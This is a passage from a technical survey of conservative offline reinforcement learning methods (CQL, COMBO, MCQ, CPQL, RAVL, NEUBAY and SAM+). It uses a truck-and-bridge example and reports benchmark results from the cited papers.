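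Once Bridge's estimate is below 9, a planner that picks the highest value takes the road, and Load's value returns from 9 to the correct 8.1. Bridge's estimate may still be far above its real value of 0 without doing harm. A policy that picks actions at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$ needs a wider gap between the two estimates. With Bridge at 8 and the road at 9, it would send 27% of loaded trucks to the bridge, and reducing this to 1% takes a gap of about 4.6.

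### Rare but good actions

CQL's caution has a cost when the unusual action is the better one. Suppose the bridge can carry loaded trucks after all. The log contains 100 loaded trucks leaving A, of which 99 took the road and one crossed the bridge. Bridge is worth 10, the road is worth 9, and the learner has both numbers exactly right. For a policy that crosses the bridge with probability $q$, CQL's estimate is

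$$9 + q - \alpha\,\frac{(q-0.01)^2}{0.01 \times 0.99}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate is highest at $q \approx 0.06$, so the learned policy takes the better route about 6% of the time. The policy would always take that route only if $\alpha$ were 0.005 or less.

The penalty depends on the action's share of the log rather than its count. With 100,000 trucks and 1,000 successful crossings, there would be little doubt about the bridge, but the same $\alpha$ would give the same 6%. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative called pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the uncertainty of each estimate. This penalty would shrink as the number of crossings grew. Pessimistic value iteration also avoids high-value actions that the data cover poorly, but only until the data cover them. CQL's theory also permits a smaller $\alpha$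 as the log grows, but the user or the tuning procedure has to lower it.

After one crossing by a loaded truck, SAM would drop the precondition "truck empty", and its planner would then take the bridge every time. One crossing is sufficient evidence only because SAM assumes that outcomes never vary. If the bridge collapsed under half of all loaded trucks, one successful crossing would be poor evidence, and CQL's low value estimate for crossing with a load would be an advantage.

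### The 2020 experiments

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with behaviour cloning and four other methods on 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, and CQL scored highest on 12. Its lead was small on data from a single policy and large on data mixed from several policies. On Walker2d data that combined random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 91.1 and the next best method scored 2.7. In the medium-sized mazes of AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must combine pieces of several logged routes, CQL succeeded in 54% to 61% of attempts, while no other method exceeded 8%.

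They also checked the lower bound by subtracting each policy's real return from its predicted value. A negative difference means the prediction was pessimistic.

| Hopper dataset | CQL | Simpler CQL | BEAR | Lowest of 20 Q-networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |

Only the two versions of CQL gave lower bounds, and the full version was much closer to the true values. Taking the lowest prediction of 20 separately trained networks, a standard precaution against overestimation, still overestimated by orders of magnitude. However, the test covers only one robot, and the averages don't show how accurate the estimates are for single actions.

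The results depend heavily on $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues adjusted it automatically during training on the robot tasks and used fixed values for Atari games. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the purpose of such tuning is to keep the estimates conservative enough without making them too pessimistic to be useful.

### COMBO: the same pressure inside a learned model

CQL learns only about states in the log. If its policy drifts into an unfamiliar state after deployment, the Q-values there have had neither training nor a penalty. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, extend the method to states that a dynamics model can reach. Yu was also the first author of MOPO, but COMBO replaces MOPO's reward penalty with pressure on the values themselves. Its objective is

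$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\rho}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim d_f}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal{B}}^\pi\hat Q^k(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

The distribution $\rho$ consists of the state-action pairs that the current policy visits in the learned model. COMBO lowers the values of these pairs, raises those of pairs in the log, and leaves alone pairs that are equally common in both. The squared part uses a mixture $d_f$, in which a fraction $f$ of the transitions is real and the rest comes from the model. With $d$ for the distribution of logged pairs, the tabular update subtracts

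$$\beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)}$$

from each target. No part of this formula estimates the model's error.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\beta$, the policy's estimated value averaged over starting states is at most its true value. This bound is weaker than CQL's, which holds in every logged state, so COMBO may overestimate the value of some of those states. Yu and colleagues present the weaker bound as an advantage because COMBO concentrates its pessimism on the model's rollouts. They also show that COMBO's average estimate on logged states is at least as high as CQL's if the policy is closer to the logged behaviour on the model's rollouts than on the logged states, which they expect to be true in practice.

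COMBO's improvement guarantee is that, with high probability, its policy earns at least the behaviour policy's return minus an amount $\zeta$. This amount increases with the sampling error, weighted by $f$, and the model's error, weighted by $1-f$, and is reduced by $\beta C/(1-\gamma)$, where $C$ measures how much more penalty the learned policy incurs than the behaviour policy. A user can therefore choose a large $f$ when data is plentiful and a small $f$ when the model is accurate. If $C$ stayed fixed, the guaranteed improvement would grow without limit as $\beta$ grew, which is impossible when rewards are bounded. A very large $\beta$ presumably pushes the learned policy back towards the logged behaviour, which shrinks $C$.

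### Which model errors COMBO can correct

Suppose a model lets a loaded truck cross the bridge and collect 10, half of the training data is real ($f = 0.5$), and the policy currently always takes the bridge. The crossing occurs in rollouts but never in the log, so COMBO subtracts $\beta/(1-f) = 2\beta$ from its target of 10. Road A–B occurs in the log but not in the rollouts, so COMBO adds $\beta/f = 2\beta$, which raises its value from 9 to $9 + 2\beta$. The road has the higher estimate if $\beta$ exceeds 0.25. Lowering the bridge's estimate to its real value of 0 would require $\beta = 5$.

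This correction works even if every network in an ensemble agrees that the truck will arrive safely, because COMBO lowers the crossing's estimated value when the crossing is missing from the log. MOReL's threshold and MOPO's penalty depend on the networks' uncertainty estimates, so they can miss errors when the model is confidently wrong.

For the same reason, COMBO can't distinguish false predictions from true ones. If the bridge did carry loaded trucks, COMBO would subtract the same $2\beta$ and reject the better route. COMBO also leaves the model uncorrected, so every rollout across the bridge produces the false target of 10 again, and the penalty has to keep outweighing it. Like MOPO's $\lambda$, $\beta$ has to grow with the value of the goal.

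COMBO doesn't correct errors on state-action pairs that appear equally often in the rollouts and the log. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 20 for a logged step whose real reward is 10. If half of the targets come from each source, the penalty has no effect and the learned value of that reward settles at 15. In a related result, Yu and colleagues show that the average penalty over the rollouts is zero when $f = 0$, because the increases and decreases cancel when the mixture contains no real data.

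COMBO does not estimate the model's uncertainty, but the bound on the Q-values in its proof contains the model's real error as an explicit term, and $\beta$ has to be large enough to outweigh it. Without knowing that error, which the algorithm never computes, nobody can tell whether a given $\beta$ is sufficient.

### COMBO's results

COMBO did best on tasks that require behaviour outside the log. On the jumping HalfCheetah task, Yu and colleagues report a return of 5,309 for COMBO, 4,017 for MOPO, 3,229 for MOReL and 741 for CQL. On the Ant task, COMBO's lead over MOReL was only 4%. In a third task, a robot arm had to learn to close a door from data collected by policies trained to open it. COMBO succeeded in 98% of attempts, MOPO in 66% and CQL in 37%. Yu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to poor uncertainty estimates, since MOPO's measure did not accurately predict the model's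 true error on the HalfCheetah and Ant tasks.

On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, COMBO averaged 66.8 and CQL 54.9. The COMBO paper tuned its method without running policies in the real environment, by picking the settings with the lowest value of $\mathbb{E}_\rho[Q] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[Q]$. This is fairer than MOPO's or MOReL's procedure, but it tends to favour the most pessimistic setting, and the paper acknowledges that it found no rule that gives one setting for all datasets.

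### Milder pessimism

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that penalties like CQL's make the value function drop sharply at the edge of the data, which makes it harder for a network to generalize to nearby actions. Their method, MCQ, gives each unseen action a value just below that of the best action the behaviour policy might have taken in the same state. For the loaded truck, Bridge would get slightly less than 9, much higher than its real value of 0, but the planner would still choose the road. If the log contained one successful crossing in a hundred, Bridge would keep its value of 10 and the planner would always choose it.

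Lyu and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. In practice we don't know exactly which actions the behaviour policy might have taken, so MCQ trains a generative network to imitate it, samples $N$ actions from the network, and uses the highest of their values. If the imitation is off by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, this value exceeds the highest value among actions the behaviour policy might take by at most $(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N)\, r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $N = 10$, this bound is still 18% of the largest possible return.

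Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce excess pessimism by changing the target instead of the penalty. CQL looks one logged step ahead and then relies on its own estimate. Their method, CPQL, follows the logged trajectory for several steps, five in the experiments. Working backwards from the end of such a segment, it computes

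$$\hat Q_i = r_i + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{i+1},\pi(s_{i+1})) + \lambda\,\hat Q_{i+1}\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on what the operator did next and $1-\lambda$ the weight on what the policy would do next. With $\lambda = 0$, the method reduces to CQL's ordinary one-step target.

In the truck example, suppose the policy would still choose the overvalued bridge. A one-step target gives Load a value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the target is $0.9 \times (0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 9) = 8.37$, so the overestimate shrinks from 0.9 to 0.27 before any penalty applies. In the loaded state, Bridge still has a value of 10 and the road has 9, so CPQL keeps CQL's penalty, but a smaller $\alpha$ can suffice. The drawback is a bias towards the operator's habits. If the operator had driven a long detour after loading, the same weight on the logged data would lower Load's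 value.

Kim and Oh prove that the target leads to the value of a mixed policy, which follows the logged behaviour with probability $\lambda$ and the learned policy otherwise. They guarantee a lower bound on value and a return at least as high as the behaviour policy's, but only for this mixture, not for the learned policy alone.

On 15 D4RL locomotion datasets, CPQL averaged 83.5, compared with 79.6 for the best of the seven other offline methods, 79.2 for MCQ and 67.3 for CQL. On Walker2d, CQL's scores changed sharply with $\alpha$, while CPQL's stayed high over a wide range of values, including small ones. But in the simplest maze with varied starts and goals, CQL succeeded in 84% of attempts and CPQL in 69%. Kim and Oh also caution that following the logged actions for several steps may lower performance on low-quality data, where one-step updates can work better.

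## A test of offline reinforcement learning with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested offline model-based reinforcement learning with a perfect model, and performance collapsed on five of nine datasets. Model errors are therefore not the whole problem. MOReL and MOPO, however, rest on the idea that optimizing a policy inside a learned model goes wrong because the model is wrong, which is also the textbook view. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes conservative model-based methods as a way to avoid exploiting model errors. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) still attributes poor policies to "inevitable model errors".

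### Replacing the learned model with the simulator

Most model-based offline methods train a policy as MOPO does, on a mixture of logged transitions and $k$-step rollouts from logged states, where $k$ is usually between one and five. The methods differ mainly in the penalty they add.

Sims and colleagues kept this procedure, including the short rollouts, but generated them with the real simulator, so every next state and reward was exactly right. The true dynamics involve no uncertainty, so MOPO's penalty and MOReL's measure of disagreement become zero. So does the penalty in MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalizes disagreement about future value. All such methods then reduce to the same unpenalized procedure, so Sims and colleagues used one set of runs to represent them all.

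The table shows average D4RL scores over six seeds. RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Penalty methods, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
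| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

With the true dynamics, the penalty methods scored below 20 on two Hopper datasets and all three Walker2d datasets. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail", which is too strong for HalfCheetah, where two of the three scores hardly changed. But no score rose by more than half a point, even though there was no model error.

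They also tested intermediate models on the Walker2d medium-expert data by blending the learned model's predictions with the simulator's. MOPO's performance broke down as the blend approached the simulator, even though they tuned the penalty weight $\lambda$ for these runs.

### Values that training uses but never corrects

The Q-learning target $r + \gamma Q(s', \pi(s'))$ depends on the estimate at the next state $s'$, which training corrects only if some transition starts at $s'$. Every state in a rollout except the last starts a transition. The last state can still be trained if another rollout reaches it before its own final step. If no rollout can, its uncorrected estimate is used in targets throughout training. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states and the use of their values in targets "bootstrapping from the void."

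To define them, let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability that a rollout following policy $\pi$ from a logged state is in state $s$ after $t$ steps. With deterministic transitions, $s$ is edge-of-reach if

$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s) > 0 \text{ for some } \pi, \qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s) = 0 \text{ for all } \pi \text{ and all } t < k.$$

The paper's formal definition lists only steps 1 to $k-1$, but step 0 has to count too, because rollouts start from logged states and those states are therefore trained on. For random transitions, Sims and colleagues replace the zero in the definition with a small threshold.

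In the truck example, suppose the learner has the true dynamics and uses one-step rollouts. The simulator ends the episode when a loaded truck tries the bridge, so that action correctly gets a value of 0. But a rollout can also send the empty truck from A along Road A–B to B, a state missing from the log. The real value of this state is 0, since no road leads back to A for loading, but no training transition starts there, so its estimated value is whatever the network extrapolates. If that is 10, driving off empty gets a target of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, which beats the 8.1 for Load, and the truck never delivers anything. Two-step rollouts can reach this state on the first step and try its actions on the second, which brings the estimate down to 0.

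Short rollouts barely discount such errors. Sims and colleagues show that an error $\epsilon$ at the end of a rollout adds $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the estimate at step $t$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $k = 5$, an error of 100 at the end still adds 96 to the estimate at step 1.

If the Q-values were entries in a table, the error at the end state would stay constant. A neural network shares its weights across states, so raising the value of a trained state can also raise the value of an edge-of-reach state next to it, which raises the next target. Suppose the network's value for the end state is always 2% higher than its value for the state before it, and rewards are negligible. Each round of updates multiplies both values by $0.99 \times 1.02 \approx 1.01$, and after 2,000 rounds they are about 300 million times as large. The policy makes this worse by choosing actions that lead to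 the states with the most inflated values.

CQL lowers the values of untrained actions in logged states. Rollouts supply the policy's own actions but leave the values of some next states untrained. Sims and colleagues therefore regard the edge-of-reach problem as the model-based counterpart of the unseen-action problem.

### Correcting 0.4% of the states

To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a simple environment in which the state is a point on a plane and the action is a displacement, so that $s' = s + a$. Rollouts start at random points in a square from $-2$ to $2$ in both directions and last 10 steps, while full episodes last 30. The learner again uses the exact dynamics. The points that a rollout can first reach on its tenth step form a band around the region it can reach sooner.

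The policy improved for about 25 epochs of training. It then began moving towards places where the Q-function had no training data, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching the band. The Q-values grew without limit and performance collapsed. The final policy steered towards an arbitrary point in the band, regardless of the rewards.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but inserted the correct values at the edge-of-reach states. This affected only 0.4% of the states used in training, and the policy learned successfully. The correction is impossible in practice because it requires the true values. But it is a stronger test of the cause than the benchmark scores, because it changes only the values thought to cause the failure.

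### Rewards too small to explain the Q-values

On the benchmark tasks, Sims and colleagues used a more indirect check. They trained on the learned model rather than the true dynamics, without a penalty, and tracked the Q-values. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, the Q-values grew exponentially to more than $10^{10}$.

If the policy had been exploiting falsely predicted rewards, the rewards in its rollouts would have to be enormous. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward $r$ per step is worth $100r$, so a value of $10^{10}$ requires about $10^8$ per step. The average reward per step was under 10:

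| Dataset | Reward in the learned model | Reward in the true environment |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A reward of 3.96 per step corresponds to a value of about 400, so the rewards cannot explain the explosion. A smaller amount of model exploitation could still have occurred, because overestimating the return by a few hundred points would be unnoticeable next to an error of $10^{10}$. The rollouts were also short and started from logged states, where a learned model is most likely to be accurate.

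### Taking the lowest of several value estimates

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) drops the penalty on model uncertainty and applies pessimism to the values instead. It trains $N$ Q-networks and gives them all the target

$$r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q^i(s', \pi(s')).$$

At states that training covers, the networks' estimates tend to be similar, so taking the minimum lowers the value only slightly. At edge-of-reach states, training doesn't force the estimates to be similar, so the lowest tends to be well below the average. In the environment on the plane, the estimates did differ much more in the outer band, and RAVL worked about as well as inserting the correct values.

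Kumar and colleagues found that even the lowest estimate from 20 Q-networks was far too high on Hopper. RAVL usually needs only 10 networks, and two differences probably help. It uses a term from EDAC, a model-free method, to keep the networks different from one another, and its rollouts include the policy's own actions, which leaves fewer values untrained.

With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 and the penalty methods averaged 38.5. The comparison slightly favours RAVL, because Sims and colleagues retuned the weight on its diversity term for this test. The other methods had no equivalent setting to tune, because their penalty is zero here and changing its weight has no effect.

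On twelve D4RL datasets, RAVL averaged 77.3 and MOBILE 80.0, both with learned models. EDAC, which applies the same kind of value pessimism without a dynamics model, averaged 76.0. The learned model thus added little on average, and most of the gain came from HalfCheetah, where RAVL scored 78.7 on the medium data and EDAC scored 65.9.

### The model error that remains

Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties work mainly by accident. Uncertainty about the dynamics tends to be higher far from the log, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so penalizing uncertainty lowers the value of those states. The correlation they measured between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value estimates was 0.49 on Hopper, 0.43 on Walker2d and 0.27 on HalfCheetah. These modest correlations fit the explanation but don't establish that it is the main reason the penalties work.

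The claim that all existing methods would fail also goes beyond what the experiment showed. The published version of MOReL plans over as many as 500 steps, and Ni and colleagues point out that its HALT state removes the need for value estimates in uncertain regions. COMBO's pessimism comes from the difference between the rollouts and the logged data, so it remains even when the model is perfect. Sims and colleagues include COMBO among the methods that fail as models improve, but they don't report running it with the true dynamics.

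Accurate models are not harmful in themselves, since someone with a perfect simulator could run whole episodes in it, which is ordinary online learning. The danger comes from improving the model while keeping rollouts short and relying on a penalty that shrinks as the model improves. The result also fits MOPO's theory. With a perfect model, a penalty of zero satisfies the theory's condition, and the model predicts every policy's value exactly. But the theorem assumes that the learner finds the best policy in the model, and training with untrained end values doesn't find it. Untrained end values may also partly explain why MOPO scored only 2.2 on Hopper data from an expert in the re-evaluation by Jackson and colleagues, because expert data cover few states and rollouts easily end outside them.

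Model exploitation remains a separate problem. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate, so the edge-of-reach effect dominates there, and that elsewhere both problems may be present. In their experiments on control from camera images, they kept the dynamics penalty alongside RAVL because it improved performance. The combination averaged 37.6, against 35.5 for the method it extends, but this difference is well within the variation between seeds.

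RAVL would not stop the loaded truck at the bridge if a learned model wrongly predicted that the crossing succeeds. The predicted step starts from a logged state, earns the reward of 10 and ends the episode, so its target contains no later value that could be untrained. All the Q-networks learn from the same false reward, so their lowest estimate is also 10. Model errors and untrained values can therefore each mislead a learner on their own.

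### Why search to the goal avoids untrained values

A symbolic planner that searches all the way to the goal has only the first of these problems, because it checks every step instead of using an estimate in place of the later ones.

Planners use heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal, to decide which states to examine first. A heuristic can be as wrong as an untrained Q-value. Suppose a planner has the truck's real action model and a heuristic that puts an empty truck at B one step from the goal. The planner examines that state first, then the empty truck at C, where no action is applicable. It goes back to try Load and finds the road plan, having examined two useless states. The Q-learner with one-step rollouts, however, treats its estimate for the empty truck at B as evidence and sends the truck there.

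A bad heuristic can also lead a planner that stops at the first plan it finds to return a longer one. If the bridge could carry loaded trucks, for example, the planner might return the three-step road plan instead of the two-step plan over the bridge. A heuristic that wrongly marks a state as a dead end might keep the planner from finding the only plan, and a slow search may run out of time, as it did on nearly half of the Driverlog problems that Mordoch and colleagues tried with the safe model. In all these cases the planner returns a worse plan or none, but not an invalid one.

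This advantage depends on completing the search. A planner that looked only one step ahead and then acted on its heuristic could strand the empty truck at B. Every action would be applicable, but the goal would be out of reach. A complete search does not protect against a wrong action model, because if the model wrongly allows the truck to cross the bridge, the search can return a plan that uses it. SAM's preconditions guard against that error, and the complete search removes the need for an end value. Pessimism in short-rollout reinforcement learning has to handle both model error and errors in the end value, so its benchmark scores don't measure protection against model error alone.

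### Long rollouts instead of penalties

NEUBAY, the penalty-free algorithm of Ni and colleagues, uses long rollouts to give untrained end values less weight. A rollout continues until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the log. For a rollout of $H$ steps, they bound the error in the first value estimate by

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \delta_j + \gamma^H \epsilon,$$

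where $\epsilon$ is the error of the end value and the $\delta_j$ are the errors that training leaves at the individual steps. The bound compares the estimate with the policy's value in the learned model, so it doesn't cover differences between the model and reality.

Scores rose sharply with rollout length. On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, NEUBAY averaged 14.8 with rollouts fixed at 3 steps, 24.8 with 10 steps and 70.6 with 256 steps. With the adaptive cutoff it averaged 80.1. When Ni and colleagues set the cutoff at the 90th percentile of disagreement on the logged data, rollouts typically lasted one to ten steps, and scores were 5 or less on 16 of 28 datasets. In these failures, estimated Q-values were far above the returns the policies achieved. These results support the explanation by Sims and colleagues, using a different agent and learned models.

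Long rollouts are usable only if prediction errors stay under control. NEUBAY uses 100 networks and a normalization layer that limits how far each prediction can move the state. Without that layer, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

Ni and colleagues also added a penalty back to see whether it would help:

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |

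On average, a small penalty made no difference and a large one lowered scores, but the effect varied widely between datasets. On the Hopper medium data, a weight of 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while on the Walker2d medium data the same weight lowered it from 106.4 to 77.9.

NEUBAY's results also depend on what the log covers. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Its average was lower than the best competitor's on all four groups of tasks, including D4RL locomotion (80.1 to 83.6) and AntMaze (28.8 to 64.9 for the best model-based method). Adding more pessimism in the mazes lowered the average at every penalty weight that Ni and colleagues tried. They blame the poor maze results on sparse rewards and the difficulty of modelling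 contact with the walls.

NEUBAY still includes some caution. The cutoff stops the learner from relying on predictions that are more uncertain than any in the log. Its Q-learning takes the lower of two estimates drawn at random from ten, though Ni and colleagues regard this as a way to stabilize training and not as deliberate pessimism. They tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. They advise adding the penalty back where safety is critical.

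*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removes the cutoff altogether, which gives a clearer idea of what pessimism is still needed for. Its dynamics model is meant to predict entire episodes, which run to 1,000 steps in the locomotion tasks. Rollouts of that length don't stop at an arbitrary point, so the edge-of-reach problem should largely disappear. Yet according to Ni and colleagues, ADM-v2 gets its strong results in combination with an uncertainty penalty. Long rollouts helped it most when the penalty was strong, and very long rollouts could lower performance when the penalty was light. The penalty presumably still guards against model error, which can build up over more steps in longer rollouts.

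## SAM+: conservative symbolic models for actions with random effects

A planner with a SAM model needs no penalty or value estimate, but only because every action in its domain has one fixed result. *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) extends SAM to actions with random effects. Its algorithm, SAM+, learns preconditions as SAM does, but for each effect it learns a range that should contain the effect's true probability. The planner then looks for a policy that does well even if every probability takes the least favourable value in its range.

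### The rule that no longer holds

Two of SAM's three rules still hold, because random outcomes don't affect when an action is applicable or what can change the state. Any action the model allows is therefore certain to be applicable in reality.

The rule that excludes an effect whenever it is absent from a post-state fails when effects are random. Suppose the loading arm at A drops one package in five, so that some logged Load actions end with the truck still empty. Under the old rule, one such action would prove that Load never loads the truck, when it proves only that Load doesn't always do so. Even fifty failures in a row couldn't exclude an effect that occurs once in a thousand attempts. Stern and Juba's proof that a safe model predicts every next state exactly depends on the old rule, so for random effects Juba and Stern give up exact prediction and aim for a probabilistic form of safety.

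The log may also contain trajectories that fail to reach the goal. Each trajectory comes from running a policy on a problem, and an unlucky outcome can end the run early. The policy need not be fixed or known.

### Treating effects as independent

Juba and Stern describe domains in PPDDL, a standard language for planning problems with random effects, and represent a state as a list of yes/no facts. With 10 facts, there are 1,024 states. If an action could have a different distribution over next states in each state, describing it would take $1{,}024 \times 1{,}023$ probabilities, more than a million.

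They avoid this by assuming that an action changes each fact independently of the others. Let $E_a$ be the set of changes that action $a$ can cause and $p_\ell$ the probability of change $\ell$. The probability that exactly the changes in a subset $E$ occur is then

$$\prod_{\ell \in E} p_\ell \prod_{\ell \in E_a \setminus E} (1-p_\ell).$$

With 10 facts, each action now needs at most 20 probabilities, one for each fact becoming true and one for each becoming false. The assumption also lets the learner pool evidence, since every logged use of the action in a state where $\ell$ was false is a trial with the same probability of making $\ell$ true.

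### Three formulas for the interval

For an action $a$ and a possible effect $\ell$, let $n$ be the number of logged uses of $a$ in states where $\ell$ did not yet hold, and $k$ the number of those after which it did. SAM+ ignores the other uses, because a truck that is already loaded stays loaded whether or not the loading arm works. The interval for the effect's probability is

$$K_\delta = \begin{cases} \left[\,1-\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},\; 1\,\right] & \text{if } k = n \\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n} \pm \sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} & \text{if } 0<k<n \\[2ex] \left[\,0,\; \dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\,\right] & \text{if } k=0 \end{cases}$$

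with the ends capped at 0 and 1. If there are no trials, the interval is the whole range from 0 to 1. The parameter $\delta$ limits the probability that an interval misses the true value.

The table gives the intervals for 50 trials, first with $\delta = 0.05$ for each interval and then with $\delta$ small enough that the intervals in the truck's model are all correct at once with probability 0.95.

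| Times the effect appeared | Each interval 95% | Whole model 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 0.53 to 1 |
| 50 of 50 | 0.94 to 1 | 0.87 to 1 |

The middle formula is Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed frequency differs from the true probability. The formula for an effect that never appeared comes from a simpler argument. If the effect's true probability were at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ trials would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, and $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ equals $\delta$ when $\varepsilon = \ln(1/\delta)/n$. For example, an effect with a probability of 6% has about a 4.5% chance of never appearing in 50 trials.

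The middle formula would also be valid for effects that always or never appear, but it gives wider intervals (0 to 0.19 for an effect not seen in 50 trials). Its intervals narrow with the square root of the number of trials, while those from the other two formulas narrow in direct proportion to the number of trials. A domain whose actions nearly always do the same thing therefore takes far fewer trials to learn.

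The paper appears to misprint the condition for the first formula. The printed condition covers triplets in which the fact already held beforehand, but the proof requires triplets in which it did not. Used as printed, it could give an interval from 0.94 to 1 for a loading arm that worked 40 times out of 50. The formulas above follow the proof.

SAM+ learns quickly because it computes all these counts in one pass through the log. For the whole-model column, it divides the permitted error equally among all the intervals. The truck's domain has four yes/no facts (at A, at B, at C, loaded) and four actions. Each action can make each fact true or false, so there are $2 \times 4 \times 4 = 32$ intervals, and each gets an error probability of $0.05/32$. In their safety theorem, Juba and Stern prove that if each interval gets an error probability of $\delta' = \delta/(2|F||A|)$, where $|F|$ is the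 number of facts and $|A|$ the number of actions, then every true probability lies inside its interval with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### Planning for the least favourable model

A model with probability intervals represents a set of ordinary models, one for each choice of probabilities within the intervals. Satia and Lave introduced such decision processes in 1973. *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) calls the sets of permitted probabilities transition credal sets. A policy has some probability of reaching the goal under each model in the set, and the lowest of these is its guarantee. The planner looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed probability, which Juba and Stern call the maximin success probability.

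Suppose loaded trucks have now crossed the bridge five times and arrived every time, while Road A–B has worked in all of 50 trials and Road B–C in 45 of 50. Only arrival counts, and a truck that doesn't arrive is lost. The observed success rate is 100% for the bridge and 90% for the roads. With $\delta = 0.05$ for each interval, however, the guaranteed success rate is only $1 - 3.00/5 = 0.40$ for the bridge and $0.94 \times 0.71 \approx 0.67$ for the roads, so the planner takes the roads. It switches to the bridge once nine loaded trucks have crossed without a loss, whereas SAM would have needed only one crossing.

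If the true model lies inside the intervals, each policy's guarantee is at most its real success probability. This holds for all policies at once, as in MOReL and MOPO.

Computing the guarantee exactly can be hard, so Juba and Stern's proofs use a simpler bound, which multiplies the lower ends of the intervals along each trajectory that reaches the goal and adds up the products. This bound can be much lower than the exact guarantee. For example, suppose the policy can try twice with the loading arm that worked 40 times out of 50. In the least favourable model each attempt works with probability 0.61, so the policy succeeds with probability $1 - 0.39^2 \approx 0.85$. The simpler bound counts 0.61 for success on the first attempt. For a failure followed by a success, it multiplies 0.61 by the lowest possible probability of failing, 0.008, which adds so little that the total is still about 0.61.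 The bound is loose because it assumes that the arm fails with probability 0.39 in the first trajectory but 0.008 in the second, and no single model allows both.

*Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* (2021) describes a heuristic by Delgado and colleagues that handles the pessimistic problem even when the number of states is exponential. The paper solves the opposite problem, in which the planner assumes the most favourable probabilities in the set. This optimism suits exploration, as in R-MAX.

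### Matching the demonstrators, and the data it takes

A model whose intervals all run from 0 to 1 is always safe and never useful, so Juba and Stern also prove that SAM+ is approximately complete. They assume a fixed distribution over problems and a planner, human or otherwise, whose policies solve a problem drawn from it with probability $p$ and take $L$ steps on average. If half the problems are unsolvable and the policies solve 80% of the rest, $p$ is 0.4. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the SAM+ model then contains policies with an average guaranteed success of at least $p - \varepsilon$, provided that the number of trajectories $m$ satisfies

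$$m \ge \frac{4096\,|A|^2|F|^3L^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^4\varepsilon^4}\,\ln\frac{4|F||A|}{\delta}.$$

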